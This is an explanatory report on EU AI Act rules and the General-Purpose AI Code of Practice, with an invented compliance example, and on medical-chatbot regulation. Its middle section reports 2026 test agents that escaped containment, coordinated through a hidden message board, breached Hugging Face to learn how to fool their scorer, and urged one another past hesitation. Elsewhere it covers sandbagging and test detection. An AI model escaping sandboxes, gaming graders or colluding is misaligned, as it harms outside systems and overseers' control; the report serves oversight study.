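But a test of ability is easier to manipulate than a count of operations. A provider that wants to avoid the rules has a reason to make its model score badly, and one that wants to impress customers may train its model on the test questions. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled testing and fresh questions to prevent both. The result also depends on whether the model can use tools such as web search during the test, and they leave that decision to policymakers.

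A large training run is harder to hide because the cloud company that rented out the chips has records of it. But Erben and colleagues aren't sure the AI Act gives the authorities a right to see those records.

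## The EU code of practice: assessing a model throughout its life

Once a model is in the systemic-risk tier, Article 55 of the AI Act requires its provider to evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The article doesn't explain how, or how often, to do these things. Those details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks providers to keep assessing systemic risks before and after release.

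Companies choose whether to sign the code. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under Article 55 and must show in some other way that it meets them. The Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but following it isn't conclusive proof.

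### The framework and the first tests

In this invented example, a company is about to train its first model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The training run will use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company hopes to release the model on 1 September. It commits to the run on 4 January and notifies the Commission on 18 January, the last day the Act allows.

It then has to write a Safety and Security Framework, a document on how it will manage the systemic risks of its models. The company must approve this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which means by 15 February, and in any case at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must have access to an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval. The framework covers:

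- the trigger points at which the company will run extra tests
- the levels of risk it distinguishes, the safeguards each level requires, and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable
- estimates of when it will have a model beyond the highest level its models have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to go ahead
- who in the company is responsible for which part of the work
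- how the company will update the framework.

The code suggests defining trigger points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, the compute used to answer requests, or "affordances", meaning what the model's surroundings allow it to do, such as use tools. It gives no values for these, so one company could test its model every week and another only twice during training, as long as each justified its choice. The invented company decides to test after every 10^25 FLOP of training, at the end of each training stage, and before giving the model a new tool.

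Tests at trigger points may be fully automated and don't have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations. In May, after 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the half-finished model solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises that would each take a professional about an hour, up from 5% at the first checkpoint. The company may continue training, but it has to decide whether the result warrants a broader or deeper assessment. Because the rise is steep, the company adds harder exercises that would each take a professional a day.

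A company new to this can borrow from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluation organisation METR based mainly on the code and wrote from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer. METR left placeholders in some sections and warned that the example might not fully comply.

### Deciding whether to release the model

Before releasing a model, the company must carry out a full assessment. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, divides this into identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must reduce them and start again.

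Every provider must consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider also has to look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The examples it must draw on range from economic security to animal welfare and include sexual images made without consent. The code still might not have stopped the abuse of Grok. Much simpler apps could already make such images, so xAI could honestly have concluded that the risk wasn't specific to the most advanced models and left it out.

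The provider judges where a risk comes from by looking at the model's capabilities, its tendencies (such as a disregard for the law) and its circumstances, including its tools and number of users. The provider's purpose for the model is not one of these factors, but the provider must describe how it expects people to use the model.

For each risk, the company then writes scenarios. The code requires an appropriate number of them, at an appropriate level of detail, and leaves the rest to the company. For example, a criminal group with modest skills might use the model to find a flaw in software that many hospitals run, write code to exploit it and lock the hospitals out of their records. The company needs a scenario like this to interpret the model's scores on hacking tests. It has to know whether the model can do each step, and whether a modestly skilled person could do them with its help.

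The analysis starts with information that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, expert interviews and the abilities of competing products. Testing comes next, with methods that include question sets, attempts by testers to get round the safeguards, and "uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model. Some testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of exercises can only reveal abilities that somebody thought to look for.

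Testers must try to bring out the model's full capabilities, working at least as hard as the attackers in the scenario could and giving the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model does worse on a test than it could. The company gives them a version with as few safeguards as possible and enough time, which for most evaluations means at least 20 business days. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searched for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified.

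Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of each harm, as in the earlier worked example. It can use labels such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

### Tiers, margins and safeguards

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company compares its results with risk tiers that it has defined itself. For each of the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. The invented company uses these for cyberattacks:

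| Tier | The model solves | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 30% of the hour-long exercises | Training to refuse harmful requests; monitoring of accounts |
| 2 | At least 30% of the day-long exercises | Hacking abilities available only to vetted customers |

The finished model solves 55% of the hour-long exercises and 10% of the day-long ones, which puts it in tier 1.

The company also has to include a safety margin to allow for improvements after the test, abilities the testers failed to bring out, and safeguards that users find ways around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The company chooses ten percentage points, so it will treat the model as tier 2 once the model solves 20% of the day-long exercises. At 10%, the company judges the risk acceptable with the tier 1 safeguards.

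If the risk had been unacceptable, the company would have had to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess it again. The rule applies to development as well as release, so a bad enough result in May could have stopped the training.

A provider must also protect the model from theft, at least against a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. It must also guard against insiders, which under the code can include AI models. A model is exempt from the security rules if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

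By the day it releases a model, the company must give the AI Office access to a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, any available reports from outside evaluators, and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. It also lists the foreseeable conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim report without delay.

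The company doesn't need the office's approval, whereas makers of the riskiest medical devices did need approval under the 1993 rules. The office may see the full reasoning as late as three weeks after the public starts using the model.

### After release: a tool, a jump and an incident

The company has to monitor the model for as long as it is on the market. It can do this by collecting complaints, paying people who find faults, studying usage logs in ways that protect privacy, and watching public forums. It must also give independent researchers free access to the model's most capable version and to a version with as few safeguards as possible. The company can't punish researchers for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

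An update to the Model Report, with a full assessment behind it, is due whenever the company has reasonable grounds to think its original reasoning has been materially undermined. The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions the company listed in its report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for example through more training, new tools or more computation per answer.
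- People use the model differently, or have built it into different products, to a material extent.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Better tests or other developments suggest that the assessment was materially wrong.

On 1 November, the invented company wants to let the model run programs on customers' computers. This is a deliberate change to what the model can do, so the company must complete the assessment and the update before customers get the new tool. It can reuse any part of the September assessment that still holds. With the tool, the model solves 16% of the day-long exercises, which is below the company's 20% cutoff, and the release goes ahead. The company must give the AI Office access to the new report within five business days of its approval.

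If a customer had connected the model to the same tool without the company's help, the company would only have had to respond within a "reasonable amount of time" after finding out.

On 15 January, outside researchers discover that several copies of the model, checking one another's work, solve 34% of the day-long exercises. Nobody has retrained the model, so a classification by training compute would not change, but the model has passed the limit for tier 2. The code sets no deadline in days for the new assessment, and the testing alone could take a month. The company can't leave the model unchanged for that long, because it may keep offering the model only if the risk is acceptable. On the same day, it restricts the hacking abilities to vetted customers, and then it starts the assessment.

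On 10 March, the company learns that criminals have stolen a vetted customer's account and used the model to copy patient records from a hospital. The deadline for its first report to the AI Office depends on what happened:

| Result of the model's involvement | First report due | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company becomes aware of its model's involvement | 12 March, if the attack also did this to the hospital's emergency service |
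| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days | 15 March |
| Death of a person | 10 days | 20 March, if a patient died as a result |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 25 March |

The company has to report the incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was responsible, even without proof. After the first report on 15 March, it has to send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, so the next is due by 12 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, its final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days, by 19 June. It must keep the records for at least five years.

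Some reviews are due even if nothing goes wrong. A provider must send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed since the last report or the provider will release a more capable one within a month. The provider must also review the framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if, for example, an incident suggests that the framework is inadequate.

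The third ground on the list would cover a shift in use like the one in the earlier worked example. But the code would probably not help the job applicants there, because ranking people for jobs doesn't require the abilities of the most advanced models.

### The lighter route

A provider can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already judged safe. In December, the invented company releases a cheaper model, also above the compute threshold, and compares it with the September model. The new model qualifies, for a given risk, on three conditions:

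1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The new model scores no higher on short tests of general ability and of the ability relevant to that risk, apart from negligible differences.
3. The company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The company must still identify the risks and send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. It doesn't need outside evaluators before or after release. If the new model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates.

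This saves much repeated work, but it has two weaknesses. Models on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as the safe reference without having gone through the full assessment, and the provider only has to know enough about such a model and have no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe.

The other weakness is that the provider has a long time to respond if the reference turns out to be less safe than it thought. In the example, the September model loses its status as a reference on 15 January, at least until the company has dealt with the risk. The company then has six months, until 15 July, to find another reference for the cheaper model or complete the steps it skipped, compared with five days to report a cyberattack. Its other duties continue, and it would have to act sooner if it had reason to think the cheaper model was dangerous too.

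### An older method with a different starting point

Much of this comes from ordinary risk management. ISO 31000, an international standard for organisations of any kind, has the same sequence of identifying, analysing and evaluating risks, treating them, and monitoring the results. Article 9 of the AI Act applies a similar loop to hiring tools. The main difference is that a provider under the code starts from what the model can do and the harm that could follow, rather than from an intended purpose.

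This approach is older than the code. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues contributed guidance on high-consequence AI risks to a voluntary American framework. They asked developers to look beyond intended uses and to reassess a system after training, when developers could see what it had learned to do.

The code also assigns responsibility in a way familiar from other industries. It divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. A board committee or similar body oversees it. Executives who run the research or the products are responsible for the risks that come from their work. A chief risk officer or equivalent supports and monitors those executives, and must not also be in charge of research or products. An internal auditor or outside party checks whether the arrangement works.

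The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets these rules, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries and gives providers a detailed checklist. It focuses on the division of responsibilities because that most needs clarification.

The borrowed method works less well for AI because there is less data on past harm. A fire insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire from a long record of house fires. There is no comparable record of attacks carried out with the help of an AI model, and each new model may differ from those involved in any recorded attacks. This is probably why the code accepts labels instead of numerical estimates.

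### What tests can miss

Even a well-run test leaves room for rare failures. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get the model to help with an attack, and it refuses every time. If the true rate of success is p, the probability of 3,000 failures in a row is

(1 − p)^3000

For p = 1 in 1,000, this comes to about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, but they can't say much more. At a rate just under this limit, nearly 100 of 100,000 attempts by the public would succeed. This assumes that the public's attempts resemble the testers', which is optimistic because some users will be more inventive.

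The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review by a large group of experts, concludes that test results from before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It also warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of tests. Yoshua Bengio chaired the review and was one of the chairs who led the drafting of the code.

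The code counts it as deception when a model detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms. The code requires providers to use state-of-the-art techniques to reduce this risk, but if those techniques are poor, a provider can comply fully and still misjudge its model.

The safety margin has a similar limit. In the invented example, the score on day-long exercises rose from 10% to 34% in four and a half months, more than a ten-point margin allowed for. A margin of 25 points would have been large enough, but the company would have had to treat the model as tier 2 from the start, and nobody could have known in September which margin was right.

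The code doesn't rely on a single test, so a later assessment may find what the first one missed. Repeating the assessment helps if the first test was too short or the testers weren't skilled enough. It helps less if the model recognises tests, because each repetition could then fail in the same way. In that case, monitoring real use is more valuable than another round of tests, but it only works once somebody is using the model, and for a biological attack that could be too late.

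### How much depends on the provider

The provider writes the scenarios, sets the trigger points and tiers, picks the safety margin, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release the model. If the invented company had set the limit for tier 2 at 50% instead of 30%, the researchers' discovery in January would not have moved the model into that tier, even allowing for the margin, though the model's score and the danger to hospitals would have been the same.

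There are reasons to let providers set their own limits. The provider knows the model best and can test it months before anyone else. If the drafters had written fixed scores for hacking ability into the code in 2025, those scores would probably be out of date by now. A provider also can't quietly move its limits when a model exceeds them, because it must state them in advance, record every change to the framework and explain each change to the AI Office.

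The code provides for some outside checking, but it is incomplete. Evaluators must be independent of the provider, though the provider chooses them. The AI Office gets the framework and the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require, and can compare one company's tiers with another's. The public may get a summary, but only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A competitor or a journalist therefore usually can't check whether a company's limits are lax, which in practice leaves most of the checking to the AI Office.

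### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the four main powers that the AI Office has had since 2 August 2026:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can demand access to a model and evaluate it, or have somebody else do so.
- Under Article 93, it can order a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It normally talks to the provider first, and can make any promises from those talks binding.
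- Under Article 101, it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading answers and refusals of access can also lead to fines.

Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The first requests for information went out on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", though Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, thinks they were not that simple. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, wanted to know how companies prevent humans or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access outside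 evaluators get, what companies do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor models after release. These questions closely match parts of the code. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

The Commission did not send the requests to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and it can fine the company for ignoring that one too.

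In September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. He also confirmed that incident reports had to state precisely what a company planned to do. Cornelißen notes that Regnier would not say when the Commission had received a report from OpenAI about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported on time, whichever of the code's deadlines applied. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

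Other outsiders also help the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent experts, a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, and a confidential tool through which people who work with providers can report violations. The chairs of the code had recommended such a tool. An employee may be the only person who knows that a company has ignored its own limits and is willing to tell the regulator.

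The office's staff is small. In the statement published with the code, its chairs supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. A year later, Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36. Three days later, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* on plans for 38 more people to monitor AI companies. Even if none of those 38 were among the 36, the total would be 74, fewer than the 100 the chairs supported.

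The chairs assumed that between 5 and 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If 15 providers each had two models among their most capable, the six-monthly updates could produce 60 reports a year, in addition to any prompted by incidents or new tools. A few dozen people could read that many reports, but they could hardly repeat the tests behind them, and a report can look sound even when the tests were flawed. By October, the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace of enforcement and its resources, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

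The office had been talking informally to OpenAI and Anthropic. That month, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the Commission demanded information from both companies after cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, says both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient. The attacks happened while the companies were testing their models, and some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the office's authority. The code covers development before release, but because it is voluntary, it can't give the office powers beyond those in the Act.

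## AI agents that caused harm during testing

One of the cases behind the Commission's October demand occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't discover the attack until a week after it had ended.

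### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

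*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both research organisations.

On 8 July, agents found a way to leave messages for one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of the platform's servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that they reached five customer datasets, but that Hugging Face found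 no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped.

The agents were trying to pass the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI emphasizes the search for ready-made answers. Wijk and colleagues' explanation fits the later stages better, because OpenAI says that most agents already had the right flag by then. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

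The investigators relied on OpenAI for their data. The company chose which dates they could examine, and they couldn't run the research model themselves. They also used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading, and found that these agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The findings on motive are therefore less certain than the number of agents involved, which comes largely from a simple text search.

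### Would a list of uses have included it?

The research model was intended for internal research, and the test was intended to measure hacking ability. Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list either purpose as a high-risk use, and the duties for high-risk uses hadn't taken effect yet anyway.

The concept of foreseeable misuse doesn't fit well either, because the agents caused harm while OpenAI's staff were using them as planned. Each agent had instructions to use only the specified flaw.

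Lawmakers could add an entry to the list for hacking tests run with the safeguards off, much as governments license laboratories that handle dangerous germs. That entry would have covered the July tests, but not the events that led up to them. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't open some files it needed for a spreadsheet tried to get out of its test environment. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database and left a note asking other agents for it. To cover those cases, the list would also have to include ordinary tasks such as filling in spreadsheets.

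### A model that was never on the market

The duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act apply once a model is on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the incident probably falls outside the EU's reporting rules, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes research models before release and Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product goes on sale.

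The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. An unplanned escape is unlikely to count as this kind of testing.

The Commission may have a better case on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind 5% of the attackers, than on the model behind the other 95%. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied part of a private dataset into a public one. If OpenAI was already selling the model in the EU in early July, it had a duty to assess its systemic risks, and it would be hard to describe the test as taking place before release.

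OpenAI's statement of 21 July, quoted by Cyber Daily, called the research model "pre-release", but in August the company said it had never intended to release it. The difference matters because the EU's code of practice covers the development of models intended for the market. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the research model might have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data.

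The Act could have covered internal models, since a regulator can measure a model's capabilities whether or not anyone sells it. The Act excludes them because it follows product safety law, which mostly assumes that a product can hurt the public only after it leaves the factory. That assumption suits geotextiles better than AI agents, which can cause harm during testing.

### What OpenAI had checked

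OpenAI had designed and tested an environment meant to contain the agents and prevent uncontrolled internet connections. The company also used AI monitors to read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The monitors covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not the ExploitGym tests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The main ones were these:

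| Date | What OpenAI saw | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the messages were |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run | The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known gaps and restarted the tests on 7 July |
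| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

A lifecycle assessment could have caught the risk during training. Agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch over the course of one of the research model's training runs, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

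The decision to restart on 7 July is harder to excuse. By then, OpenAI knew that its internal service had been compromised, and staff had linked earlier suspicious activity to the same kind of test. OpenAI treated the problem as a set of security holes and fixed those it had found, but the agents found another the next day. A reassessment would also have covered why the agents were looking for holes and what they might do if they found more.

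In this case the test itself was dangerous, yet most schemes for assessing AI put the thorough tests just before release, on the assumption that testing is safe. Testing whether a model can break into computers requires an environment that will contain the model if it can do so, and the first risk assessment therefore has to come before the test.

### The official responses

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, about two weeks after the attack became public. According to Constantin, it sent its first requests for information later that month, asking companies, among other things, whether they run their models in environments the models can't escape. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the companies.

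Thomas Regnier, the spokesman who raised the possibility of recalls on 11 September, also said it was high time for providers "to get their house in order", as Cornelißen reports. In May, the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, had already mentioned restricting models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. A recall would have done little about the research model, because it wasn't on the market. OpenAI had stopped using and training that model on 25 July, before the Commission had any power to order it to do so.

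The October requests went to both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected anyone based in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the two companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. If the Commission adopts that theory, it will have to explain how a duty that begins when a model goes on sale can apply to a model that was never on sale.

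California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (Deccan Chronicle, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are, and that its poor security practices made the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

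The foreseeability argument depends on what OpenAI knew and when, not on whether the model had a listed purpose or was on sale. OpenAI's own account of May, June and early July is good evidence for the state. The company has conceded that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI can answer that the attack resulted from what it called in its technical report a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The agents also used previously unknown flaws. Whether the harm was foreseeable may therefore depend on how precisely the court describes it. OpenAI could hardly have foreseen this exact attack on Hugging Face, but by 7 July it could have foreseen that agents in these tests might get out again and use outside systems without permission.

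The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab". This reply may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes the problem sound more foreseeable.

### The same model with more power

Dubach argues that the incident involved a system of agents, not only a model, because the agents' tools, permissions and network access also mattered. Later experiments by OpenAI support this. OpenAI measured how often agents in ExploitGym tried to compromise infrastructure, then gave the agents the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, with no change to the model.

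Time mattered as well. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The research model was also about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size would not have singled it out as the more dangerous of the two. (Its share of the attackers isn't a clean comparison either, since that depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI started.)

Cooperation can have a much larger effect than one might expect. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 500 chance of making any one of them. These odds are invented. A single agent would complete the attack once in 125 million attempts. If 700 agents tried separately, the chance that at least one would succeed is still only about 1 in 180,000. But if they share what they find, the group needs just one agent to make each discovery, and its chance of success is

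(1 − (1 − 1/500)^700)^3 ≈ 0.43

The calculation assumes that the agents' attempts are independent, but copies of the same model tend to get stuck in the same places, so a group's real advantage would be smaller. Even so, a test of one agent could make an attack look practically impossible when a group would have a good chance of carrying it out. Wijk and colleagues think the July agents together achieved some things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, although they didn't run experiments to confirm this.

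Agents also changed one another's goals. One agent noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one carried on. Other agents refused to take part. The purpose the agents were pursuing moved far from the one in OpenAI's documents, which stayed the same throughout.

The European Commission says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is designated as having systemic risk, and the code of practice asks providers to consider both. But a provider can only assess the access it knows about, and these agents were supposed to have no internet connection and no way to talk to one another. The Commission's draft rule on classifying linked agents as one system wouldn't have helped, because it applies only to agents that together serve a listed high-risk purpose.

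### Was this just bad security?

A reasonable objection is that this has little to do with classification. OpenAI ran the test because it already suspected that its models were good at hacking, and it would have learned nothing new from a label saying so. The security around the test failed. Many agents shared the same credentials, the monitors weren't running, and the people who saw the early warnings didn't get them to the people who could have stopped the tests. The remedies in OpenAI's technical report are mostly familiar, such as stronger isolation and several independent layers of protection. On this view, regardless of the models' legal classification, a company with good security could have run the same tests on them without harming anyone.

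This is mostly right about the immediate causes. Putting a system in a legal category doesn't fix a network vulnerability. The events of 27 June also show that a warning can reach the right test and still have no effect if staff let the test continue.

Deciding where to put security is a kind of classification. OpenAI had stronger safeguards for products it offered to customers than for some of its internal tests. In effect, it treated release as the point when a model became dangerous. The AI Act is based on much the same assumption, so OpenAI could have complied with it and still left some internal tests with weaker safeguards.

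OpenAI has since changed its rule and now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all training and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its newer Astra class, the requirement also covers all other use with tools. This rule classifies models by capability, and it applies long before release. OpenAI wouldn't have needed it if it thought the incident was purely a matter of network security.

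It is less clear how well the monitoring will work. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved those monitors after studying this attack, so they may do worse on the next one. Küsters is more sceptical, because spotting bad behaviour in one record is much easier than raising a useful alarm across millions.

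Staff also have to decide what to do about an alert. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, staff following this rule would have stopped the run eleven days before the agents set up the message board they used to attack Hugging Face.

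## Chatbots that answer medical questions

Medical regulators decide whether a product is a medical device based on the use its maker intends, then expect the maker to keep reassessing the product for as long as people use it. Chatbots fit this system badly because most have no official medical use, but people often ask them medical questions. ECRI, a nonprofit healthcare research organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*.

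### How intended use makes software a medical device

Under US law, a medical device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify. How much harm a device could do affects how strictly the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it, but not whether it is a device.

A company could try to stay outside the definition by denying any medical intention, but the FDA doesn't have to believe it. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, the government's online copy of the relevant rule, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the label. The FDA can infer that intent from several kinds of evidence:

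- what the company claims on labels, in advertisements, or in other spoken or written statements
- how it designed the product, or what the product is made of
- how it distributes the product
- whether it knows that people offer or use the product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises.

Suppose a company sells a "decorative" lamp that gives off exactly the blue light doctors use to treat jaundice in newborns, and ships most of its stock to maternity wards. Under the FDA's rule on intended use, as revised in 2021, the agency could conclude that the lamp is a medical device even if the company never promotes it as one. The law firm Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) explains that under the older principle, the company's own statements determined its intent. Those statements are now only one kind of evidence the FDA can use.

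Under the rule, the FDA can't infer a new intended use for a device it has already authorised, or exempted from review, solely from the company's knowledge that health professionals use the device for something else. This protects the makers of products that doctors use "off label", but not the maker of a chatbot that never went through the FDA. The agency can treat that company's knowledge of what its users do as evidence of intended use.

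The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 also classifies software as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a specific medical purpose, such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. Regulators still determine that purpose from the manufacturer's documents, which now include its clinical evaluation. The definition doesn't mention how software is designed or known to be used, so on its face it gives European regulators fewer grounds than the FDA has for treating a chatbot as a device. The preamble excludes software for general purposes, even when people use it in a hospital. A chatbot that avoids device law in this way also avoids the AI Act's high-risk category for regulated products.

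Suppose a company sells the same language model as two products, a general assistant with a notice that it isn't intended for diagnosis and an app that identifies rashes. A user sends the same photo to both, and both reply that the rash is probably eczema and that a steroid cream should help. If it is ringworm, the cream may make it worse in either case. But the rash app is a medical device in both the EU and the United States, while the assistant is probably not one in the EU, and its status in the United States depends on how much weight the FDA gives the notice. The argument over whether vendors of general assistants can disclaim hiring uses under the AI Act is about much the same problem.

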